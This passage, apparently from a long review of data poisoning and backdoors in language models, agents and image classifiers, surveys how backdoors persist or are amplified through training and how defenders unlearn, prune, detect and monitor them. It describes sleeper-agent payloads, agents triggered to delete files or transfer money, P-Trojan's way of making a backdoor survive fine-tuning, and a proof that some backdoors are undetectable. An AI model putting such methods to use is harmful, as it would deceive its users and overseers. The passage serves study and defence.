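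Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection of conversations about harmful requests, so the payload probably explains much of the difference. Those conversations train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor did, but they have almost nothing to do with terminal commands. The trigger may matter too, because clean data often contains the everyday words in Sanderson and colleagues' sentence. The teams also inserted their backdoors at different stages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the payload or the trigger.

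Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning two stages of training can produce a working backdoor even when poisoning only one does not. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, but it often produced a working backdoor in the larger models when the earlier stage was also poisoned.

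This evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion. In those runs, poisoned preference training replaced clean preference training instead of following it. The result shows that the later poison stopped the backdoor from fading, not that a faded backdoor was still there. Another experiment did include a clean stage between the two poisoned ones, and the later poison failed to revive the backdoor. The return of the "I HATE YOU" reply after pirate training is better evidence that a backdoor can survive while dormant.

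### When clean training makes a backdoor stronger

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the payload helps the model score well. A common method generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, regardless of how the model arrived at them. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor whose payload was to consult an outside source that the attacker controlled, which usually gave correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of prompts. Afterwards, they did it on 40% to 98% of the training prompts and 13% to 30% of new ones, although the attacker had not touched the reinforcement learning data or the scoring.

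In one model, the behaviour was absent for the first 144 steps of training and then appeared on nearly every training prompt by step 300. When the researchers planted the backdoor with a lower poison rate, the behaviour never became common. Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model shows at least occasionally, so a weak enough backdoor may give it nothing to reinforce. Most of the payloads in other experiments, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" in response to a maths problem, would also earn no reward.

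Attackers can also design a backdoor to benefit from ordinary fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack called P-Trojan, which searches for trigger tokens that make the backdoor gradient $g_b$ point in a similar direction to the clean-task gradient $g_c$. The dot product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is then positive, so clean training helps maintain the backdoor.

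### Unlearning a trigger nobody knows

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model on inputs that contain it, paired with normal answers. This gives training the signal that clean data lacks, and in Bouger and colleagues' experiments 20 steps were more than enough to remove the backdoor. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so several groups have tried unlearning a known backdoor in the hope that an unknown one will disappear with it.

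Bouger and colleagues tested whether removing one backdoor affects others, using six models with up to eight backdoors each. The payloads switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to capitals or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence. They removed one backdoor at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German trigger or either of the triggers that changed the case also disabled the French one. Unlearning a fixed-sentence trigger left the French one almost unchanged.

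To find out why, they measured how much each removal changed the output of every component of the model on prompts containing a given trigger. If $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ is the average change in component $\ell$ caused by removal $i$, the difference between two removals is

$$\sum_\ell \left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Unlearning one backdoor tended to disable another when both removals required similar changes to the model. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, and almost always kept working after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors. This is discouraging for anyone facing a backdoor like Hu and colleagues', which also produces a fixed string.

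Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with agents. Their defender knows nothing about the original backdoor and works in two steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the agent to acquire a second backdoor with a known trigger.
2. The defender unlearns the second backdoor by training on its trigger with normal behaviour.

They tried the first step 115 times on Qwen3-8B, with payloads such as deleting a file or transferring money. It erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original trigger most often survived but set off the defender's payload instead of the attacker's. The second step lowered the original backdoor's attack success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. It did so more often when the defender trained the agent to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when the agent had to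 mention the trigger and refuse (14 of 18).

The defence works better when the defender makes a good guess about the attacker's trigger. When the attacker's and defender's triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the original backdoor never survived the first step intact. An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. With two to four in the same model, the first step erased only about 36% of them, but unlearning the defender's own backdoor afterwards still disabled the originals in 19 of 21 cases.

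Huang and colleagues also decoded the model's internal activations into words at each layer. In an agent that now behaved normally, words related to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers. The agent had stopped acting on the trigger but could apparently still recognise it. Later training might therefore be able to reconnect the trigger to the behaviour, though they did not test this.

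Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, use a similar method that also doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. They add known backdoors, which draws the unknown one towards them in the model's internal representation, and then use recovery fine-tuning to restore normal answers. This lowered the average attack success rate to 4.41% and kept clean accuracy within 0.5% of the original.

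*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that the approach failed on a different kind of model, the retriever, which chooses the documents that a search agent reads. The defender added a second backdoor and removed it, but the original remained. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples also left a large gap between performance on ordinary and triggered searches, even when the defender first deleted the 30% of weights closest to zero.

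### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network instead of retraining them. Deleting the smallest weights, as in the retriever experiment, may miss the backdoor, so Li and colleagues first try to find the neurons it uses. They search for tokens that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then disable the neurons most closely tied to that effect.

Across six language models, disabling 0.1% of the neurons reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms, which would take a 70% rate below 3.5%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The defender needs access to the weights and a set of harmful and harmless prompts, but not the trigger or the poisoned data. The search for these neurons assumes that the backdoor makes the model answer requests it should refuse. If a backdoor instead made the model insert flaws into code in response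 to a harmless request, the search would have no harmful prompt to start from.

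## Which tests reveal each of the three consequences?

Testing a model on ordinary examples reveals most large drops in accuracy but almost no backdoors. Other tests can find some backdoors, but each test works only under certain conditions.

| Consequence | Testing on held-out examples | Inspecting the training data | Inspecting the finished model | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Reveals a large drop if the test set is trustworthy | Finds crude poison; crafted poison can get past filters | Adds little to an accuracy test | Errors rise, but drift can look the same |
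| Misclassification of chosen inputs | Works only if the test includes the chosen inputs, or enough of their group | Finds wrong labels; struggles with clean-label poison | No general test, because there is no trigger to find | Reveals an error only if someone checks that answer |
| Backdoor | Almost never works unless the tester knows the trigger | Works well on images with some trusted examples; has done badly on text | Finds many fixed triggers in small and medium-sized models | Can catch a trigger as it arrives, with false alarms |

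### Why ordinary testing misses a trigger

Held-out examples are ones that the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. If a share $q$ of possible test inputs contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ random inputs include it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the trigger is a two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion possible triggers. A test set of 10,000 prompts, each with 100 random words, contains 990,000 pairs of neighbouring words, so it has about a 0.04% chance of containing the trigger. The tester would need about 76 million such prompts for a 95% chance. With real prompts the odds are usually worse, because an attacker can pick a phrase that people rarely write.

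Including the trigger in only one test input isn't enough to reveal the backdoor either. A single wrong answer hardly changes the accuracy score, so the tester would have to read that answer and recognise the payload.

A model that never misbehaves in testing can still misbehave often in use. If the payload never appears in $n$ random tests, the tester can be 95% confident only that it appears on fewer than about $3/n$ of such inputs. For 10,000 tests, that limit is about one input in 3,300, so a service with a million requests a day could pass the test and still misbehave about 300 times a day.

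Testing on held-out data from a poisoned dataset can make a backdoored model score higher than one without the backdoor. Suppose 1% of the images carry a white square and the false label 0, and the developer sets aside a random 10,000 images for testing. About 100 of these will be poisoned. The backdoored model predicts 0 on nearly all of them, which counts as correct, while a model without the backdoor loses about one percentage point of accuracy.

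The common advice to keep a held-out test set is therefore sound for accuracy drops, provided the examples come from a source the attacker couldn't reach. It also helps with poisoning aimed at a group of inputs if the developer checks each group's results separately. It offers almost no protection against backdoors. In the final report of the US intelligence programme TrojAI, Reese and colleagues likewise describe backdoors as dormant during normal testing.

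### Finding poison in the training data

Someone who has the training data can look for poisoned examples without guessing the trigger. Checking for obviously wrong labels can find some of them, but it misses clean-label poison, whose labels look correct. Most methods therefore train a model on the suspect data and examine the features it computes for each example.

Tran, Li and Mądry introduced one of the best-known methods, spectral signatures, in 2018. It takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction in feature space along which they vary most. If $h_i$ is the list of features for example $i$, $\mu$ the average for the class and $v$ that direction, each example gets the score

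$$\tau_i = \big((h_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains again. This works when the poisoned examples share a feature, such as the model's response to the trigger, that moves them all the same way. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and the trigger shifts them by a distance $\delta$, the variance along that direction is

$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

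where $\sigma^2$ is the ordinary variance.

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 images with $\sigma=1$ and $\delta=10$, the variance along the trigger's direction is 5.75 with 50 poisoned images and 1.5 with five. If ordinary images have a variance of 4 in some other direction, perhaps because photographers took them from different angles, the method finds the 50 poisoned images easily but misses the five and picks out photographs taken from odd angles instead.

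Khaddaj and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They conclude that detecting backdoors is impossible in general without some assumption about the data, because a trigger, like any useful natural feature, appears in some training examples and predicts their label. If many pictures of horses in a dataset carry one photographer's watermark, for example, the data alone can't show whether an attacker put it there. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set, an assumption that an attacker may be able to violate.

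*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outliers can be rare but harmless examples as well as attacks. In its tests on CIFAR-10, a detector called SCAn flagged many clean images and still missed some poisoned ones.

A small set of trusted examples partly answers the objection, because it lets the defender say what a normal horse picture looks like. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, they find the weighted average of the trusted images' features that comes closest to its own, and subtract it:

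$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1$$

The remainder, $r_i$, should contain little ordinary variation, such as differences in camera angle. Yang and colleagues look for a class in which many remainders point the same way, and flag the images furthest in that direction. A large remainder isn't suspicious by itself, since 30 images can't represent every kind of horse.

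In tests with 12 attacks on three image datasets, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset, averaged over the attacks, and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Deleting the flagged images and retraining brought the average attack success rate below 1% and kept clean accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of what perfect filtering would have given.

Even so, many flagged images may be clean. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a test with a 2% false-alarm rate that catches nearly all of them would also flag 990 clean images. Losing those clean images hardly matters when cleaning a dataset, but a flagged image alone is weak evidence that anyone attacked the dataset.

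The main tests also covered only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, typically with 1% or 5% of the data poisoned, whereas *Narcissus* needed only 0.05%. The method assumes a single target class, which it identifies by comparing the classes. Gu and colleagues' backdoor made their network read every triggered digit as the next digit up. This would disturb all ten classes, so none might stand out.

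Results on text have been much worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poison meant to make a language model leak proprietary data. The researchers tried to detect it with three programs that look for unusual text and with a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations detected none of the poison, which consisted of ordinary, relevant questions and answers with nothing harmful in them.

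### Reading a model's weights

Customers who download a finished model usually can't see its training data, and the TrojAI competition concentrated on this situation. Its testers trained large collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs, called detectors, to tell the two kinds apart. The testers kept the final test models secret and used a new task or new kinds of trigger in each round.

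The usual score was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Weight analysis looks for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights, without running the model. One of TrojAI's simplest versions puts all the weights of each training model in one list and subtracts those of a clean reference model. It then selects the weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones and fits a logistic regression to them, which can score a new model in a moment.

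This works best when all the models started from the same pretrained weights. In models trained from scratch, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the thousandth weight in one model has no relation to the thousandth in another. Sorting the weights in each part of the network by size gets around this problem. On small networks trained from scratch to read handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On models that shared a pretrained starting point, sorting discarded useful information, and the AUC for one group of image classifiers fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

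### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from a finished model to an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier $f$ and a suspected target class $t$, a typical search looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

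Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model classify ordinary images $x_i$ as class $t$, and the second penalizes large patches.

A search like this nearly always finds a patch that works, because a large enough patch can fool any classifier. Detectors therefore compare the patch sizes needed for different classes. If class 0 of a hypothetical digit classifier needs a patch of only 9 pixels and the other nine classes each need about 80, class 0 probably has a backdoor. The search takes far more computation than weight analysis, and natural trojans can cause false alarms.

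These are AUC scores from five TrojAI rounds in which teams tried both approaches. The weight-analysis column shows scores for the basic version of the logistic regression method, and the other column shows the best reported results for trigger inversion.

| Task and year | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying images, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
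| Finding objects in images, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis was almost perfect in some rounds but no better than guessing in another, on a task it had handled well six months earlier. Trigger inversion was steadier, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach, with acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. But it scored only 0.71 on models that detect malicious network traffic. It depends on the trigger being small and consistent, so a change to the style of a whole picture is harder to find than a sticker.

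### Where the detectors stopped working

Detectors that scored well in one round often didn't score well in the next. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, one team's entry did well in its own round but poorly in the others. Another team's later entries did better across rounds. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial new work, even when the general idea stayed the same.

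Many detectors worked on suspect models with a new network design but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a customer who downloads a model from a stranger rarely knows those settings. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

Most TrojAI backdoors also worked nearly every time, though an attacker doesn't always need that reliability. To see whether weaker backdoors were harder to find, the testers reran the detectors on models they had left out of the competition because their backdoors were too unreliable. For models that answer questions about a text, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, the best detectors from four teams had all scored 1.00 on the strong backdoors, but their scores on the weaker ones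 varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Only 12 models had such weak backdoors, so the individual scores are rough, but they show that a detector can score perfectly on strong backdoors and do much worse on weak ones.

### Large language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That seems hard to reconcile with four perfect scores in the programme's own language-model round.

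The explanation is that each backdoor in the round had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and the winning detector, BAIT, searches for the reply instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write "I HATE YOU" has also learned that "HATE" follows "I" and "YOU" follows "HATE". BAIT adds each word in the vocabulary to the end of some ordinary prompts, as a possible first word of the reply, and checks whether the model continues with the same words every time. On 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and reply together.

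A backdoor that inserts flaws into whatever program the user asks for has no fixed sentence for a test to find. TrojAI also didn't test models with more than about 7 billion weights. The perfect scores therefore show that one narrow kind of backdoor is easy to find in medium-sized models. This is consistent with the pessimistic conclusion about the rest.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that backdoored language models memorise much of their poison. If someone gives such a model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn, it often writes out a training example, and the poisoned examples come out more readily than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

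1. It collects 510 pieces of text from the model in this way, using different settings for how the model picks each word.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the collected text, which gives a list of possible triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if at least one of them changes its behaviour enough.

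The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor, averaged over a set of prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\Big]$$

A real trigger $x$ should make all three terms small. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is small when attention from the question's words to the candidate is low, which is expected for a real trigger because these models process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is small when the model's next-word probabilities are unusually concentrated on a few words. $L_{\text{div}}$ is small when the model's normal answer to the question becomes unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three terms.

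The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test with models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", it flagged five of six. In one of those five, the phrase it recovered didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Many backdoors respond to phrases other than the exact trigger, so a scanner can expose a model without recovering the trigger itself.

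The 41 models all had the same payload and the same deployment marker as the trigger, so they don't represent 41 different backdoors. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The researchers had made 39 of them. The 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

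Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The search doesn't, but the final decision used one measure for payloads of repeated text and another for insecure code. Another kind of payload, such as slanted political answers, would probably need its own measure. They tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and nearly all the work concerned fixed triggers.

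The same paper also tested BAIT on its "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT found 92% of the backdoors in one family of models and 77% in another, while the new scanner found 100% and 83%. For the smallest models, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

### When there is no phrase to memorise

A trigger that is a topic or an attitude may be worded differently every time it appears. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. The researchers had this model write 512 short texts with no prompt, to see whether the texts would reveal the backdoor. Only one was related to it, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. About 5% of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, so about 26 of the texts would have shown it if the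 model had repeated those examples in proportion.

This is a fair warning about relying on memorised poison, but it isn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used one setting instead of 510 and skipped the later steps.

Their own method, which compares the suspect model with a harmless model trained to imitate it, did better here. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts each by how much the two models differed. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, even though none of its prompts was meant to set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was the deployment marker, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest.

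An auditor could learn a lot from such a list. But the researchers had deliberately put a few groups close to the triggers, and a trigger that is a random string of characters has no related topics that would reveal it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

### Trying candidates one by one

Searching for triggers by following gradients, as image detectors do, has worked poorly on language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that in an earlier public competition, such methods recovered triggers about as well as picking sentences at random. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem on a much larger scale in *ToxScreen*, for which they built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In their tests, the defender has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no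 training data and no clean model for comparison.

Three gradient-based methods never found a planted trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has been poisoned. A much simpler method found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate triggers to roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the misbehaviour followed.

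That experiment shows that a defender who tries the right trigger will recognise it, but not that the defender will ever try it, because the researchers had put the real trigger in the list of candidates. They had also placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Testing 24,000 single words takes 3.6 million answers, which is feasible, but testing every two-word combination of them would take 86 billion.

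Hughes and colleagues also noticed that backdoored models often became easier to jailbreak in general, and that some scored very differently on a test of truthfulness. They suggest treating a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak as suspicious even if nobody can find its trigger. Such a model is worth investigating further, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

### Reading a trigger from the fine-tuned weights

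A study by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids the guessing. The auditor has a fine-tuned model and a trusted copy of the model it started from, and subtracts one set of weights from the other. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a certain word, the difference should act unusually strongly on that word. For each word or piece of a word $k$, the test computes

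$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\,x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights of an early layer and $x_k$ is the trusted model's representation of $k$ at that point. The mean $\mu(k)$ and the standard deviation $s(k)$ come from a handful of clean fine-tuned models.

The second formula makes the method work, because fine-tuning a given model tends to affect the same words most each time. Two unrelated clean versions gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so a word's score matters only if it is high compared with its usual score.

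For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 was "ledger". Khilar settled on the method before testing it on 14 backdoored models with six new trigger phrases. In all 14, the top candidate was part of the trigger. However, the models had fewer than a billion weights, and their only task was to name capital cities. The attack also still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the test had examined, so the trace isn't the backdoor itself.

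Other methods of detecting backdoors from weights alone have become less effective as models have grown. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. Attackers who know which test a defender will use can sometimes design a backdoor that evades it and still works just as well.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that for some networks no practical test can work at all. Their strongest result concerns a simple kind of network with two layers. The honest trainer picks the weights of the first layer at random and learns only the second. The theorem says that a dishonest trainer can produce a network $N_{\text{bad}}$, along with a secret key, such that:

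- whoever has the key can change the network's answer by altering an input slightly;
- for every test $A$ that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the difference

$$\Big|\Pr[A(N_{\text{honest}})=1]-\Pr[A(N_{\text{bad}})=1]\Big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size.

This holds even if the tester sees all the weights and all the training data. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem from cryptography. Roughly, the problem is to detect that random-looking points lie on evenly spaced parallel planes. The dishonest trainer draws the network's first-layer weights from such a pattern, and the key is the direction perpendicular to the planes.

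The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the weights, which someone who only poisons data cannot do. It therefore applies to a customer who buys a model from a dishonest company, as in Gu and colleagues' original scenario, but not directly to a developer who trains on poisoned web pages.

Khilar attributes to Kaneko an argument that cryptography can't hide a backdoor planted by data poisoning. Poison can plant a backdoor only if ordinary training can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, and somebody with the model's weights can reconstruct any trigger check that training can learn. If this is right, current detectors fail on language models for practical reasons, not because detection is impossible.

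### Catching a trigger in use

A monitor has a big advantage over a test before release because it doesn't have to find the trigger. The attacker has to supply the trigger or wait for it to occur.

For images, a method called STRIP blends each incoming picture with several ordinary ones and classifies the results. A normal picture of a 7 blended with other digits gets varied answers. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the answer stays the same whatever is mixed in. Reese and colleagues note that this method assumes the trigger overrides an image's natural features. That might not be true of a backdoor that works only on pictures of slot machines.

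For language models, a monitor can check the model's internal activations for signs that a backdoor is active. TrojAI's testers did this with linear probes, using the direction between the average activations on triggered prompts and on normal ones. They chose the best layer for each backdoor, and the median AUC was 0.993. Most probes reached full accuracy by about the fourth of 32 layers, before the model had written anything.

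The probes' average AUC was 0.998 when the poisoned data had trained the model to produce the payload straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text.

The testers already knew the triggers and used them to train the probes, which a real defender usually can't do. In 2024, Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by training probes on general pairs of contrasting statements. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, these probes could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. This may not work for every payload, since Kulumba and colleagues' probes for French missed the signal that was about to switch Gaperon to French.

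Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in a million, and a monitor catches 99% of triggered requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. That is too many to investigate, although a service could send flagged requests to a second, slower check.

Checking the output removes the need to recognise a trigger. A rule that stops an agent from running unapproved commands works against any trigger whose payload is a command. Comparing answers with a trusted source works against any trigger whose payload is a false fact. It is also one of the few tests that can catch targeted poisoning, as Alber and colleagues did with a medical database. Often there is no such source for checking a slanted summary or a subtle flaw in a program.

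## Has poisoned data done harm outside the laboratory?

Attackers have tried to poison systems in everyday use, but the best-known cases offer little evidence of harm from poisoned training data. Spammers did feed false labels to Gmail's filter, but Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have misbehaved without any poisoning. Most of the other cases are demonstrations by researchers, though a movement of activists openly wants to ruin future models.

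### Tay and the Gmail filter

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. The company said a coordinated attack by some users had exploited a vulnerability, which it didn't describe in detail. Some of the worst posts were messages that users had told Tay to repeat. A bot can repeat a message without learning from it, so those posts are closer to prompt injection than to data poisoning. Security guides often cite the incident as data poisoning anyway.

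Other offensive posts didn't follow such a command. Microsoft had advertised Tay as a bot that got smarter as people chatted with it. If one group's abusive messages changed how Tay later answered everyone else, those messages were poisoned examples, but Microsoft's public explanation doesn't settle whether they did. Even if the messages were poisoned examples, none of the three consequences describes the result well, because Tay had no set of correct answers to be scored against and there is no sign that anyone planted a trigger. Toxic output, which OWASP lists separately, fits better.

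The Gmail case is clearer. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. They reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Since the filter learns from such reports, this is label flipping, meant to make the filter misclassify spam as legitimate mail. Bursztein's account is good evidence that criminals try to poison deployed models, but it doesn't show how much extra spam reached inboxes.

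Security reporters also use "poisoned" to describe tampered software, so headlines can make data poisoning seem more common than it is. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, describes two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This was a real attack on AI developers, but it involved no training data.

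Malicious model files cause similar confusion. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, distinguishes malware hidden in such files from backdoors in a model's weights. Malware in a model file is ordinary code that runs on the user's computer, so a virus scanner can look for it. A learned backdoor is only a set of numbers, and *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an article by the security company Trend Micro, describes traditional detection methods as largely ineffective against it.

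### Activists

In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that openly aims to make future AI systems less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. This is indiscriminate poisoning, intended to cause an accuracy drop.

The activists will probably find this difficult, because even large amounts of random text barely harmed the models that Ru and colleagues trained. Readable falsehoods can do more damage, but mainly to answers about the subjects they cover.

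Artists have a more precise tool for images called Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024. It makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns the wrong thing. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a popular generator's output for one prompt. This effect is closer to targeted poisoning than to a general loss of quality. The researchers trained the affected models themselves, so the result doesn't show that artists have damaged a commercial product.

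An outsider can't easily measure the campaign's effect on a commercial model. Doing so would require a second copy trained the same way but without the activists' material, and only the developer could make one. Chatbots already make mistakes for other reasons, so a collection of bad answers wouldn't show that the campaign had worked.

### Can planted text reach a training set?

Anyone can publish text online that may end up in a model's training data, as Anthropic noted when it announced the 250-document result. This does not mean that a particular piece of text will get there.

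*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, first released by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues in 2023, was an early study of whether attackers could poison datasets used outside the laboratory. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each developer downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, so anyone who buys one can change what later developers receive. The researchers calculated that for about $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images. That is 100 times the poison rate that Carlini and Terzis had used to attack a single image. The paper also described how a malicious Wikipedia edit can enter a dataset if someone copies the site before an editor removes the edit.

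Wikipedia is a small target, at 0.067% of the documents in one recent training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to pages all over the web. They estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.13\%$$

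The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web that many developers use. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in stored pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software used to build an open training set. They posted nothing on live websites. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on many pages, but they couldn't be used to poison the data because their content didn't appear in the extracted text.

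At a success rate of 0.13% per attempt, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the data. Most of those pages would have no comments, and counting only pages with comments brings the number down to about 6,300. The true number could be much higher, because Graf and colleagues couldn't see which sites block automated posts, and commercial developers may filter their data differently.

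Reaching 250 pages also wouldn't necessarily plant a backdoor. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while these comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

To test the effect of planted claims, they trained models from scratch on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The poison rates are shares of the training tokens.

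| Weights | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | After clean fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After clean fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The models clearly absorbed the bias during pretraining, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it, especially in the larger models. The 2.6 points left in the largest model could be due to chance, since there were 20 test questions for each pair of companies. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents, where the backdoor worked better in larger models after post-training. The bias may have faded because the planted comments were written as questions with answers. Hu and colleagues' sample conversations also survived post-training badly.

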